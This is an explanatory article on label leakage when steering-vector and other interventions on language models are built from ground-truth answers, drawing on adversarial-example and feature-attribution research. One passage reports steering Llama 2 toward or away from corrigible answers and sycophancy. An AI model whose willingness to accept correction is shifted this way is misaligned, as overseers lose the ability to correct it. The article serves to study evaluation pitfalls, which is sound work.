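# Label leakage when interventions on AI models are built from ground-truth answers

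## How interventions are built from correct answers, and when that is leakage

In machine learning, label leakage occurs when information about the correct answers reaches a method by a route that will not exist when the method is used. This makes the method's score too high. Statisticians and data miners knew about the problem well before there were large language models. It has a newer form in representation engineering, the practice of reading or changing a language model's behaviour through the numbers the model computes internally. Many methods in this field start from questions with known correct answers, called ground-truth answers or labels. A researcher uses those answers to build a change to the model, called an intervention, then counts how many questions the changed model answers correctly. How informative that count is depends on which answers were used to build the intervention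 and what the intervention picked up from them.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector after layer 12 is the vector after layer 11 plus layer 12's output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

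A layer's two main parts are a set of attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. LLaMA-7B, used in much of the early work, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

Some properties of text seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of a model's activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have reported such a direction. If the direction is real, moving the activations along it should change what the model writes. A steering vector is a vector added to the activations for this purpose.

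Researchers build interventions from correct answers in the hope that a model's activations may hold more than its output shows. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared how often the model's own answers were true with how often a simple classifier, reading the model's activations, could tell a true answer from a false one. The classifier was ahead by 40%. An intervention might close some of that gap, but finding the right direction in the activations requires answers labeled as true or false.

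### Building a steering vector from multiple-choice questions

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced the simplest method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts with a question that has two options, such as "Which city is the capital of Australia? (A) Canberra (B) Sydney". The question is written out twice, once ending with the answer "(A)" and once with "(B)". These two texts form a contrast pair and differ only in one token, the answer letter.

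Now run the model on both texts and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Subtract the activation for the wrong answer from the activation for the right one. A single difference of this kind contains a good deal that is peculiar to Australia and its cities, so repeat the procedure for many questions and take the average. In symbols, for a layer $L$ and a set $D$ of questions $p$, each with a right answer $c_+$ and a wrong answer $c_-$:

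$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[\, a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \,\big]$$

Here $a_L(p,c)$ is the activation at layer $L$ when the model reads question $p$ followed by answer $c$. At run time, the researcher adds $m v_L$ to the activations at layer $L$ at every token after the user's prompt, where the number $m$ is the strength. A negative $m$ reverses the direction of the push. This is a shared intervention because it uses the same vector for every item.

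Panickssery and colleagues mostly steered behaviours rather than factual accuracy, so the "right" answer in their pairs was the one that matched the behaviour. One question is whether the model consents to its makers' wish that it speak in more slang; "yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. On 50 test questions of this kind, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, adding the vector slightly lowered the average, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it.

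An earlier method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference from a single pair of prompts. Other methods keep the pairs but summarise them differently. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) puts several methods into one notation and proves that, of all fixed vectors, the average difference brings the activations for wrong answers closest to those for right answers in mean squared distance. This follows because the constant closest to a varying quantity, by that measure, is always its mean. The theorem applies only to the pairs, so if their right and wrong answers differ in some respect besides correctness, the best vector will include that difference too.

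Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer and how strongly. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies CAA to three sizes of Llama 2, computing one vector per layer and trying each layer in turn. Scoring each setting in such a search requires correct answers. Researchers may be strongly tempted to search widely because Braun found that steering's effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours.

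### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues' method, inference-time intervention (ITI), works on individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They turned the 817 TruthfulQA questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran the model on every pair and saved each head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from that head's output. They used four fifths of the pairs to train the probes and the rest to measure their accuracy. Many probes did no better than chance. The most accurate one, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, predicted the label correctly 83.3% of the time.

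ITI ranks the heads by this accuracy and intervenes only on the top $K$. For each chosen head $h$ it needs a direction $d_h$, and the version that worked best resembles CAA: the vector from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. While the model generates text, the head's output shifts along that direction:

$$z_h^{\text{new}} = z_h + \alpha\, s_h\, d_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the head's ordinary output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream, and $z_h^{\text{new}}$ is what the layer adds instead. The last term is the intervention, which moves the head's output by $\alpha s_h$, where $s_h$ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction. Heads whose outputs vary more along that direction are therefore moved proportionally farther. The term is zero for heads outside the top $K$. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$ after a search.

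ITI raised the main TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. (The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot score well by refusing to comment.) In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without intervention. Intervening along a random direction raised it to 31.2%, and using the direction between the averages raised it to 42.3%. This suggests that the labels contributed to the gain, because disturbing the model does not explain it alone. ITI used the labels to rank the heads with probes, to compute the direction from the averages, and to choose $K$ and $\alpha$.

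### Training, validation and test items

Researchers usually divide the items into three sets before starting. Training items are used to build the intervention; in CAA, their answers go into the average. Validation items are used to choose between versions, such as layer 13 or layer 14, or a strength of 1 or 2. Test items are used only for the final score. An item is held out if its answer played no part in building, choosing or tuning the method. Only a score on held-out items estimates how the method will do on questions nobody has answered yet. Claudia Perlich, a data scientist who has studied these failures, explained why in an interview on Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*: in the worst case, a system memorises the examples it learned from, scores perfectly on them and is useless on anything new.

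In their comparison, Im and Li chose the strength for each method from six values on a validation set and reported the result on a separate test set. When items are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, which divides the items into parts, or folds, and uses each fold in turn as the test set and the others to build the intervention. Li and colleagues used two folds for most of their results, so that no test items went into finding the directions. Published protocols differ in how strictly they hold out answers.

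Perlich described how cross-validation can leak labels even when nobody breaks an obvious rule. If three of a hundred cases are positive and one of them lands in a test fold of ten, the test fold is 10% positive, while the ninety training cases are only 2.2% positive. A test fold with more positives always leaves fewer for training, so the model predicts lower probabilities where positives are more common, and scores worse than chance. The training folds therefore carry information about the held-out answers, and a second model trained on the first one's predictions across all folds can learn to reverse the pattern. In simulations Perlich described, this arrangement produced excellent predictions from purely random data, but fell back to chance on a fresh sample. The effect disappears with thousands of examples, but many contrast sets are much smaller.

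### What makes information illegitimate

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich give the standard definition of leakage in *Leakage in data mining* (2012). They define it as the introduction of information about the target, the thing a model is to predict, "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimately available depends on the model's intended use. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) gives a simple example from predicting students' final results from their activity on a learning platform. If the warning is to go out on day 14, the analyst must delete every record from after day 14 before counting clicks or submissions. The later records are accurate and in the analyst's database, but they won't be available on day 14 when the system is in use.

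A single input can also contain illegitimate information. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, cites a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. No split of the patients into training and test sets would have caught the problem, because the drug record reveals the answer in both. Perlich likewise said in her interview that when a flaw in preparing the data creates a false signal, a test set from the same data has the same flaw.

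In Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich's remedy, whoever collects the data first tags each observation to show what it may legitimately help to predict. The modeller then maintains a "learn-predict separation", which means that learning uses only legitimate data and no information from the cases that await prediction. For a steering vector, the researcher must therefore fix everything derived from answers (the average, the layer, the strength, the list of heads) before scoring starts, and apply it unchanged to the scored items. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, gives a practical version of the rule, which is to split the data first and then fit every data-dependent step on the training part alone.

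Sharma also measured the effect of breaking the rule, which depends heavily on whether labels are involved. He ran 600 paired comparisons across eight tabular datasets and three classical kinds of model, each comparing a clean and a leaky version of an analysis on the same split. He measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Rescaling the inputs with averages from the whole dataset, including test items, breaks the rule but uses no labels, and it changed AUROC by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Selecting input variables using all the labels added 1.93 points on average. Target encoding, which replaces a category with the average label of its members, added 2.42 points when the averages included test labels, even though Sharma had assigned the categories at random, so they contained no real information.

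The target-encoding result varied with category size. In a category of $c$ cases, each case's own label makes up about $1/c$ of the average. The gain for logistic regression was 5.87 points with about two cases per category and 0.61 points with fifty. Sharma's models are far simpler than a language model, and his figures do not carry over to steering. The arithmetic of averages still applies, so a test answer has little weight in a shared vector built from hundreds of answers, but full weight in a vector it determines for its own item.

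Label leakage, as the term is used here, differs from two related problems. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the model's original training data, so it can raise the score with or without an intervention. In vertical federated learning, where organisations train a model jointly without pooling their records, "label leakage" means a privacy attack in which one party infers another's confidential labels. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe this attack in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, and *LEA* (2026) also describes it.

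### One set of questions, used well and badly

Suppose a researcher has 100 two-option questions like the one about Australia, and their correct answers. She builds a vector from 60 of them, uses another 20 to choose a layer and a strength, and scores the steered model on the last 20. Without steering, the model gets 12 of those last 20 right.

If she keeps to this plan, she can use the 80 correct answers without leakage. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a method learns from labelled examples and is then applied to new ones. Anyone who later uses her vector will benefit from the same answers, because the vector was built from them.

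Suppose instead that she tries every layer on the last 20 questions and reports the best result, or computes the average over all 100. Either way, this is leakage because answers to the scored items have shaped the intervention, although each answer's influence may be small. The clearest case is a per-item intervention, which uses a separate vector for each scored question, computed as the activation for its right answer minus the activation for its wrong one. To subtract in the correct order, she has to know which option is right. For a two-option question that is the entire answer, and the direction of the vector gives it to the model. A user with a new question could not compute this vector without already knowing the answer.

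A vector can also mislead when every scored answer has stayed out of it. Say that in 54 of the 60 training questions the right answer happens to be (A). The two texts in a contrast pair always end in different letters, so their activations differ by letter as well as by correctness. As a simplification, treat the activation as a sum: something specific to the question, plus or minus a vector $\ell$ for the letter (plus for A, minus for B), plus or minus a vector $r$ for correctness. The part specific to the question cancels in the subtraction. If a share $q$ of the right answers are (A), the average difference is

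$$v = 2r + 2(2q - 1)\,\ell$$

When the letters are evenly balanced, $q = 0.5$ and the letter term vanishes. When A is the correct answer in 54 out of 60 cases, $q = 0.9$ and the vector is $2r + 1.6\,\ell$. At a layer where the model does not represent correctness in any usable way, $r$ is close to zero, so this vector mostly pushes the model towards the letter A.

Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations in their pairs by answer letter, a pattern they call "letter clustering". They could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers; for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A vector from an early layer could therefore mostly represent the letter. Keeping the question the same within each pair, which they rightly count as a strength of the design, removes the influence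 of the question's wording. But the letter has to differ within each pair, so only balancing the letters across pairs removes its influence.

If the researcher's 20 test questions come from the same source, about 18 of them will have (A) as the right answer. A vector that makes the model always choose (A) raises its score from 12 to 18 out of 20 but doesn't help it tell Canberra from Sydney. If the researcher swaps the two options in each test question, the score drops to 2.

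By the definition of Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, this is not leakage of the scored answers. The test questions were separate from those used to build the vector, and the gain would persist on new questions as long as their correct answers were skewed toward the same letters. The mistake is to attribute the gain to better judgement by the model, when the vector gave it a preference for one label, a label bias. This problem should be considered alongside leakage because it inflates scores in a similar way, through information about how the answers are distributed rather than the ability being tested. It is also easier to miss, because checking that the test answers were held out will not detect it.

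## Experiments where the true label leaked through a perturbation or an explanation

A per-item intervention can reveal the correct answer because its direction depends on that answer. Researchers found this problem in image classification years before most of the work on steering vectors. They altered an image's pixels, rather than a model's activations, to cause errors, but the model became more accurate. Another group later found a similar leak in explanations of medical predictions, where the researchers only hid parts of the input, but the choice of which parts to hide depended on the answer.

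### The fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration that makes a model misclassify it. In images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, produces one in a single step:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

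$X$ is the image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 255, and $J$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the true label $y_{true}$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_X J$ has one entry per pixel, which is positive if raising that pixel's value would raise the loss and negative if raising it would lower the loss. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

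The true label enters through $J$, so changing the label changes the loss, its gradient and the pattern of signs. For example, suppose a linear classifier with two classes scores an image by multiplying the pixels by a set of weights, $w_1$ for class 1 and $w_2$ for class 2. If the image belongs to class 1, FGSM adds $-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_1 - w_2)$, and if it belongs to class 2, FGSM adds the same pattern with the signs reversed. The pattern depends only on the label, so anyone who knew the weights could identify the class from the pattern alone. In a deep network, the pattern depends on both the label and the image.

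### Higher accuracy on images meant to cause errors

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried to make a large image classifier, Inception v3, resistant to such attacks through adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones. At each step they took 32 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, replaced 16 with adversarial versions computed from the network's current weights, and trained the network to label all 32 correctly. After 150,000 steps they tested it on 50,000 photographs not in the training set.

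They also trained a network with a different attack, the one-step least-likely-class method. This moves the pixels towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image, so it never uses the true label. They tested each network with the attack they had used to train it. The table shows how often the network's top prediction was correct.

| Attack used in training and testing | Unaltered images | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
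|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class (does not) | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

A network without adversarial training misclassifies roughly two thirds of FGSM images. If the FGSM network had fully resisted the attack, its accuracy on altered images would have been about 76.6%, the same as on unaltered ones. At $\epsilon = 8$ it was 12.1 points higher, so the alteration, which was meant to cause mistakes, must have corrected the network's answer on at least 6,050 of the 50,000 photographs.

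Kurakin and colleagues called this "label leaking". They believed that a one-step method using the true label transforms the image so simply and predictably that a network can learn to recognise the transformation and infer the label from it. The effect was weaker with other one-step methods that use the true label, and it vanished with methods that don't. It also vanished with iterative methods, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Iterative methods can use the true label too, so Kurakin and colleagues presumed that the output of these methods is too varied for the network to decode. If so, a perturbation that contains the label causes a leak only if the model can recover the label from it.

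The test photographs were held out from training. The leak occurred during scoring, when each photograph's own label was used to create its perturbation, so a check for overlap between training and test items would have missed it.

### A test for leaked labels and the predicted-label remedy

Kurakin and colleagues also defined label leakage for a single image. Their definition compares two adversarial versions of the image, one made with the true label and one made without it. The label has leaked if the model classifies the first version correctly and the second incorrectly.

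They applied this test to a classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2014 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Leakage was greatest at $\epsilon = 0.3$ (with pixel values from 0 to 1), where the network leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack also caused many errors, and the network still did worse on altered images than on clean ones. Leakage can therefore occur without raising accuracy above the clean level, though accuracy above that level is a sign of it. If the attack made without the label is simply stronger, the test will also count some images as leaked for that reason alone.

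To prevent label leakage, Kurakin and colleagues recommended that researchers measure robustness with attacks that use the label the model considers most likely instead of the true label. This predicted label depends only on the image and the model, so a perturbation built from it can't bring in outside information about the answer. The two labels produce different perturbations only when the model misclassifies the clean image, and those are the images where knowing the true label could raise the score.

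Replacing the true label with the predicted label helped much less in training. Kurakin and colleagues compared networks trained with several methods for 90,000 steps, testing most of them with true-label FGSM. At $\epsilon = 8$, a network trained on predicted-label FGSM images classified 40.9% of images correctly, hardly better than the 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training. Training with the least-likely class gave 76.2%, and training with the true label gave 85.3%, though leakage had inflated the last figure. They therefore recommended using the least-likely class or a random one to make training images.

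The predicted label nevertheless became common in both roles. CleverHans, a software library of adversarial attacks, uses the model's predictions in its FGSM code unless the user supplies true labels, which its documentation says is to avoid label leaking. *PixelDefend* (2017), which presents a defence for image classifiers, used predicted labels to generate training images so that the network couldn't simply retrieve the true ones. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018), however, kept true-label FGSM because it did more damage than the least-likely-class method and a randomised variant, both to an ordinary network and to networks trained on any of the three. That is a reasonable argument for training on true-label FGSM, but it doesn't make a test score trustworthy if the test perturbations leak the true labels.

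### Does the network really read the label?

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, disputed the cause. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with adversarial images made only by the least-likely-class method. No perturbation in training had used a true label, so the network could not have learned to read the label from the perturbation. It still classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at $\epsilon = 16$, compared with 92.3% of clean ones.

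Na and colleagues argued that the effect is a natural result of adversarial training. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, on the assumption that moving along it will keep raising the loss. To test this, they measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean and altered images, averaged over 128 test images. In the adversarially trained network, the correlation fell quickly as $\epsilon$ grew and was slightly negative for $\epsilon$ between about 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, going further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a larger perturbation helps the network. They offered this only as a possible reason, and the correlation varied widely between images.

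Na and colleagues removed the true label from training but not from the test, because FGSM images always depend on it. When they tested the same network on least-likely-class images, which don't use the true label, accuracy rose from 88.3% at $\epsilon = 2$ to 90.7% at $\epsilon = 16$, still below the clean level. The accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class network rose much less, from 72.8% to 73.4%. The shape of the loss can therefore explain why a larger perturbation does less harm. In both sets of results, though, accuracy exceeded the clean level only when the test perturbation used the true label. Na and colleagues' result shows that this can happen even when the network hasn't learned a code from true-label perturbations.

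Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) gave a related explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They showed that a network can do well in one-step adversarial training by making the attack weak instead of becoming robust. The loss then curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient poorly predicts where it is high, an effect called gradient masking. In an Inception v3 that Kurakin's group had trained with the least-likely-class method, the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.02, compared with 0.13 in an ordinary Inception v3. The network's error rate was 26.6% on one-step perturbations computed on the network itself and 36.3% on perturbations computed on an undefended network.

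Gradient masking can make a network look robust when it isn't. But a weakened attack should leave accuracy near its clean level, so masking alone doesn't obviously explain a 12-point increase. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) treats label leaking and gradient masking as separate problems. It describes label leaking as a shortcut in which the network infers the label from the perturbation, and gradient masking as the more general and severe failure.

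Later research on adversarial training mostly followed the second problem. Researchers usually addressed it by training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack of many small steps. Label leaking does not occur with PGD training, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). AutoAttack, a suite that combines multi-step PGD with random search, became the standard for measuring robustness, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes. Both require a lot of computation, so researchers still work on one-step training and its main failure, catastrophic overfitting. In an example from Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a network's accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data, while the network continued to resist FGSM.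 Pan attributes this to weights drifting in directions that barely change the training loss, which results in gradient masking. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) instead attributes catastrophic overfitting to shortcuts in the network that are enough to defeat one-step attacks, and neither explanation requires the network to decode a label.

### Explanations that make the answer look too likely

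The other line of work concerns feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on a model's prediction. These parts, called features, may be words in a medical note or patches of an image. An explanation is the set of features with the highest scores, say the top 10%. Popular methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are class-dependent, meaning the user picks a class and gets scores for that class. If a researcher picks the true class for every test case, the explanations depend on the true labels.

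Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, worked out what follows from this. Write $e(x, y)$ for the attribution scores for input $x$ and class $y$, and $x_{top_n(e)}$ for the $n\%$ of features that score highest. $F$ is the true distribution of the data, so $F(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ for someone who has seen all of $x$ and uses it perfectly. Their first lemma states that for some methods that use the true label, and some data,

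$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{top_n(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

Part of the input can predict the label better, on average, than the whole input does. The proof is an example with two features. The feature $x_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The explanation shows $x_1$ if $x_1$ favours the true label, and the uninformative $x_2$ otherwise. Suppose $x_1 = 0.1$ and the label is 1. The full input gives this label a probability of 0.30, but the explanation shows only $x_2$, which gives 0.50. If $x_1 = 0.9$ instead, the explanation shows $x_1$ and the probability is 0.70 either way. The explanation never lowers the probability of the true label and sometimes raises it. Averaged over all cases, the log-probability of the true label is about −0.65 with the full input and −0.55 with the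 explanation (closer to zero is better).

Jethani and colleagues give a clinical example with invented numbers. A discharge summary contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain", and the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation built for the outcome "readmitted" could omit the word "denies", because it counts against that outcome. The remaining words seem to report chest pain, and the chance of readmission now appears to be 80%. Every word in the explanation comes from the summary, but the choice of which words to omit leaks the label.

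The second lemma covers scores $e(x)$ that depend on the input alone. For these, the inequality above cannot hold for any data. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the features shown are computed from $x$ and nothing else, their information about the label must have come through $x$, so they can't contain more of it than $x$ does:

$$I(x; y) \ge I(x_{top_n(e(x))}; y)$$

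where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

A method that uses the model's predicted label $\hat{y}$ falls under this lemma, since $\hat{y}$ is itself computed from $x$. Here Jethani and colleagues reach the remedy that Kurakin and colleagues had recommended for images, but their third lemma shows a limit to it. For some methods and some inputs $x$,

$$F(y = \hat{y} \mid x_{top_n(e(x,\hat{y}))}) > F(y = \hat{y} \mid x)$$

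so the explanation makes the prediction look more certain than it is. In their example there are two yes-or-no features, and class 1 is certain if the first is present and the second absent. Otherwise its probability is 0.5. The model always predicts class 1, and the explanation shows the first feature if it is present and the second if it is not. When both are absent, the reader sees only that the second is absent and would put the probability at 0.9 instead of 0.5. In other cases the explanation makes class 1 look less likely than it is, which is how the second lemma can still hold on average. A predicted label removes the leak of the true answer, but a doctor reading one patient's explanation could still be misled.

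### Tests on three clinical datasets

Jethani and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using ten attribution methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. They hid all but the top-scoring features and measured the probability a model gave to the true label. An ordinary model can behave unpredictably when most of its input is missing, so they used a second model trained on inputs with random parts hidden. With nothing hidden, the second model did about as well as the original.

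Seven of the methods were class-dependent. When these methods used the true label, many of them gave better predictions from a subset of the features than the second model did from all the features, on all three datasets. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the size of the difference in numbers.

An excess of this kind could also arise without leakage, because the second model is imperfect and may have learned to handle small subsets better than complete inputs. Jethani and colleagues addressed this with two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which they call distribution-aware because they choose features to keep all the predicted probabilities close to those from the full input. These methods never use the true label, so by the second lemma they cannot leak it on average, and any excess they show must come from the model's errors. FastSHAP-KL showed a slight excess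 on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries, both smaller than that of the class-dependent methods. This makes leakage the more likely main cause of the class-dependent methods' excess. The comparison isn't conclusive, because different methods select different features and the model's errors may depend on which ones remain.

They then repeated the comparison with predicted labels. The last two columns of the table give the average log-probability of the true label across subsets of all sizes, for the best method of each kind.

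| Data and task | Cases explained | AUROC of the original model | Best distribution-aware method | Best method using the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings: a conduction fault | 2,163 | 0.997 | −0.068 | −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs: severity of diabetic eye disease | 2,500 | 0.947 | −1.400 | −1.443 |
| Discharge summaries: readmission within 30 days | 584 | 0.775 | −0.618 | −0.614 |

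The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap on every dataset except the retinal photographs. Without the true label, neither kind of method was clearly better, and Jethani and colleagues don't generally recommend one over the other. They advise against class-dependent methods when the true label selects the class.

### What carries over to activation interventions

These experiments are most relevant to per-item steering, in which the steered activation depends on both the question and its right answer, just as an FGSM image depends on the picture and its label. Steering may make the leak easier to exploit. FGSM points away from the right answer, so the image classifiers benefited from it only after adversarial training had changed how they responded. A steered language model usually keeps its original weights, but it can exploit the leak without extra training if the vector points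 towards the right answer along a direction that affects the model's output.

Kurakin and colleagues' test for a leaked label can be adapted to this case. The researcher rebuilds each vector using the model's own first answer instead of the true one, then counts the questions that the model gets right only with the vector built from the true answer. With two options, the rebuilt vector is identical where the model was right and reversed where it was wrong, so it always pushes the model further towards its first answer. The original vectors could raise accuracy only on questions the model had got wrong, and there their direction depended solely on the true answer. If the rebuilt vectors work as intended, they will increase the model's confidence without correcting any of its mistakes, which is close to the problem in Jethani and colleagues' third lemma.

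The discharge-summary example is relevant to interventions that look safer, such as steering with one fixed vector. A researcher might still decide separately for each scored question which layer to steer, how strongly, or whether to steer at all. If she consults the correct answer when deciding, her choices can leak it even though the vector doesn't contain it.

In the image experiments, a score above the clean level was obviously wrong because FGSM should lower accuracy. A steering vector is supposed to raise the score and can do so without any leak, so a large gain doesn't prove leakage. The second lemma doesn't rule out such a gain, because it concerns the best prediction anyone could make from the input, and language models often fall short of that, as Li and colleagues' probes suggested. How much of the gain leakage could account for depends on where the scored answers entered the procedure.

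Neither line of work tests a shared vector. A vector built from separate training questions can't leak which answer is correct for a particular test question. Jethani and colleagues defend class-dependent explanations in a similar situation, where the user picks one class and keeps it for every case, for example to learn which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing. A shared vector can still carry a label bias, and building it from the model's predictions instead of the true labels would not remove that bias if most predictions were the same letter.

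## How much a score can rise at each point where test answers enter

Test answers can enter a steering experiment through a vector built for each item, a vector shared by all items, a direction scored on the same items used to build it, or a layer and strength chosen by test score. This can raise the score by only a point or two, or all the way to perfect. The four calculations below use simplified models with stated assumptions to show how large the increase can get. They do not estimate the leakage in any published result.

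Bits are a useful measure of leaked answers. If the $K$ options of a question are equally likely, learning which one is right takes $\log_2 K$ bits, which is one bit for two options and two bits for four. The answer key to 200 two-option questions therefore contains 200 bits.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on what such information can do. Suppose an analyst looks at the data and then chooses which of many results to report. On average, the reported result exceeds its true value by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$. Here $\sigma$ measures the random spread of a single result, and $I$ is the amount of information about the noise in the results that went into the choice, in units of about 1.44 bits. For $n$ two-option items with random answers, one score has a spread of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. If the choice used $B$ bits, the limit becomes

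$$\text{average rise above chance} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2}{2n}} \;\approx\; 0.59\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

The limit on how much a score can rise depends on the number of leaked bits per item. If one bit leaks for every item, the limit is 59 points, which rules nothing out because a perfect score is only 50 points above chance. If eight bits leak for a whole test of 200 items, the limit is 12 points.

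### Illustration 1: a separate vector for each item

Suppose a researcher computes each item's vector from that item's right answer, and the model can follow the vector. The vector then supplies the full $\log_2 K$ bits for each item, and the model can score 100% with no skill. A vector computed from only the question and the model supplies none of these bits, as Jethani and colleagues' second lemma implies.

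A single vector can hold far more information than a multiple-choice answer. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised one input vector per text until Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the text exactly, reaching about 1,438 tokens on average. The vector reduced the model's total prediction loss on the text by about 4,400 bits, roughly 2,200 times the two bits in a four-option answer. It didn't make the model more capable, since accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks fell when such a vector was placed in front of the input, even when the original text was still included.

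Whether the model can use the information in a vector depends on where the vector is added. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters optimised a separate steering vector for each sentence they wanted GPT-2 to produce. They measured success with BLEU, a word-overlap score that is 100 for a perfect copy. Adding a vector at layer 6 of 12 at every step gave a score of 100, while adding one just before the output gave 6.7. An ordinary contrast vector is not optimised this way, but it needs to convey only one or two bits.

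A leak may affect only some of the items. Suppose a share $q$ of them receive the answer and the model gets the rest right at its usual rate $a$. The score is then

$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $a = 0.40$, this is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.40 = 0.46$. Out of 100 questions, the leak supplies 10 correct answers and the model gets 36 of the other 90 right. A six-point gain could therefore come entirely from a leak on a tenth of the questions.

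The formula assumes that the leak falls on items regardless of whether the model would have got them right without it. If the researcher steers only items that she knows the model got wrong, every leaked answer corrects an error and the score is $0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50$. This is called oracle gating, and here it raises the score by four points with the same number of leaked answers. A model that sometimes ignores the vector gains less. If it follows the vector on 80% of the randomly chosen items and gets the rest of those items wrong, the score is $0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44$.

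### Illustration 2: one vector for every item

Now assume that the researcher adds the same vector $v$ to every item's final activation, and that the model converts this activation into token scores linearly. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, writes this step as $\ell_i = u_i^{T} h$: the score of token $i$, called its logit, is the dot product of the activation $h$ with a fixed vector $u_i$ for that token. With two options, the model picks A when A's logit is higher. After steering, A's lead over B is

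$$(u_A - u_B)^{T} h \;+\; (u_A - u_B)^{T} v$$

The second term is the same for every question, so steering moves every item by the same amount in the same direction. If A and B are tied before steering on each of two questions, and A is right on one and B on the other, no choice of $v$ will get both right. A shared vector of this kind therefore can't encode a separate answer for each item.

It can, however, raise the score when the answer key is uneven, as in the earlier example where the right answer was usually A. If 70% of the right answers are A, a large enough push towards A scores 70%. This requires knowing only which letter is more common, which is at most one bit for the whole test, and training answers with the same imbalance supply that bit just as well. Russo and Zou's limit covers inflation that disappears on fresh data, so it doesn't apply to this gain, which carries over to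 any data with the same imbalance.

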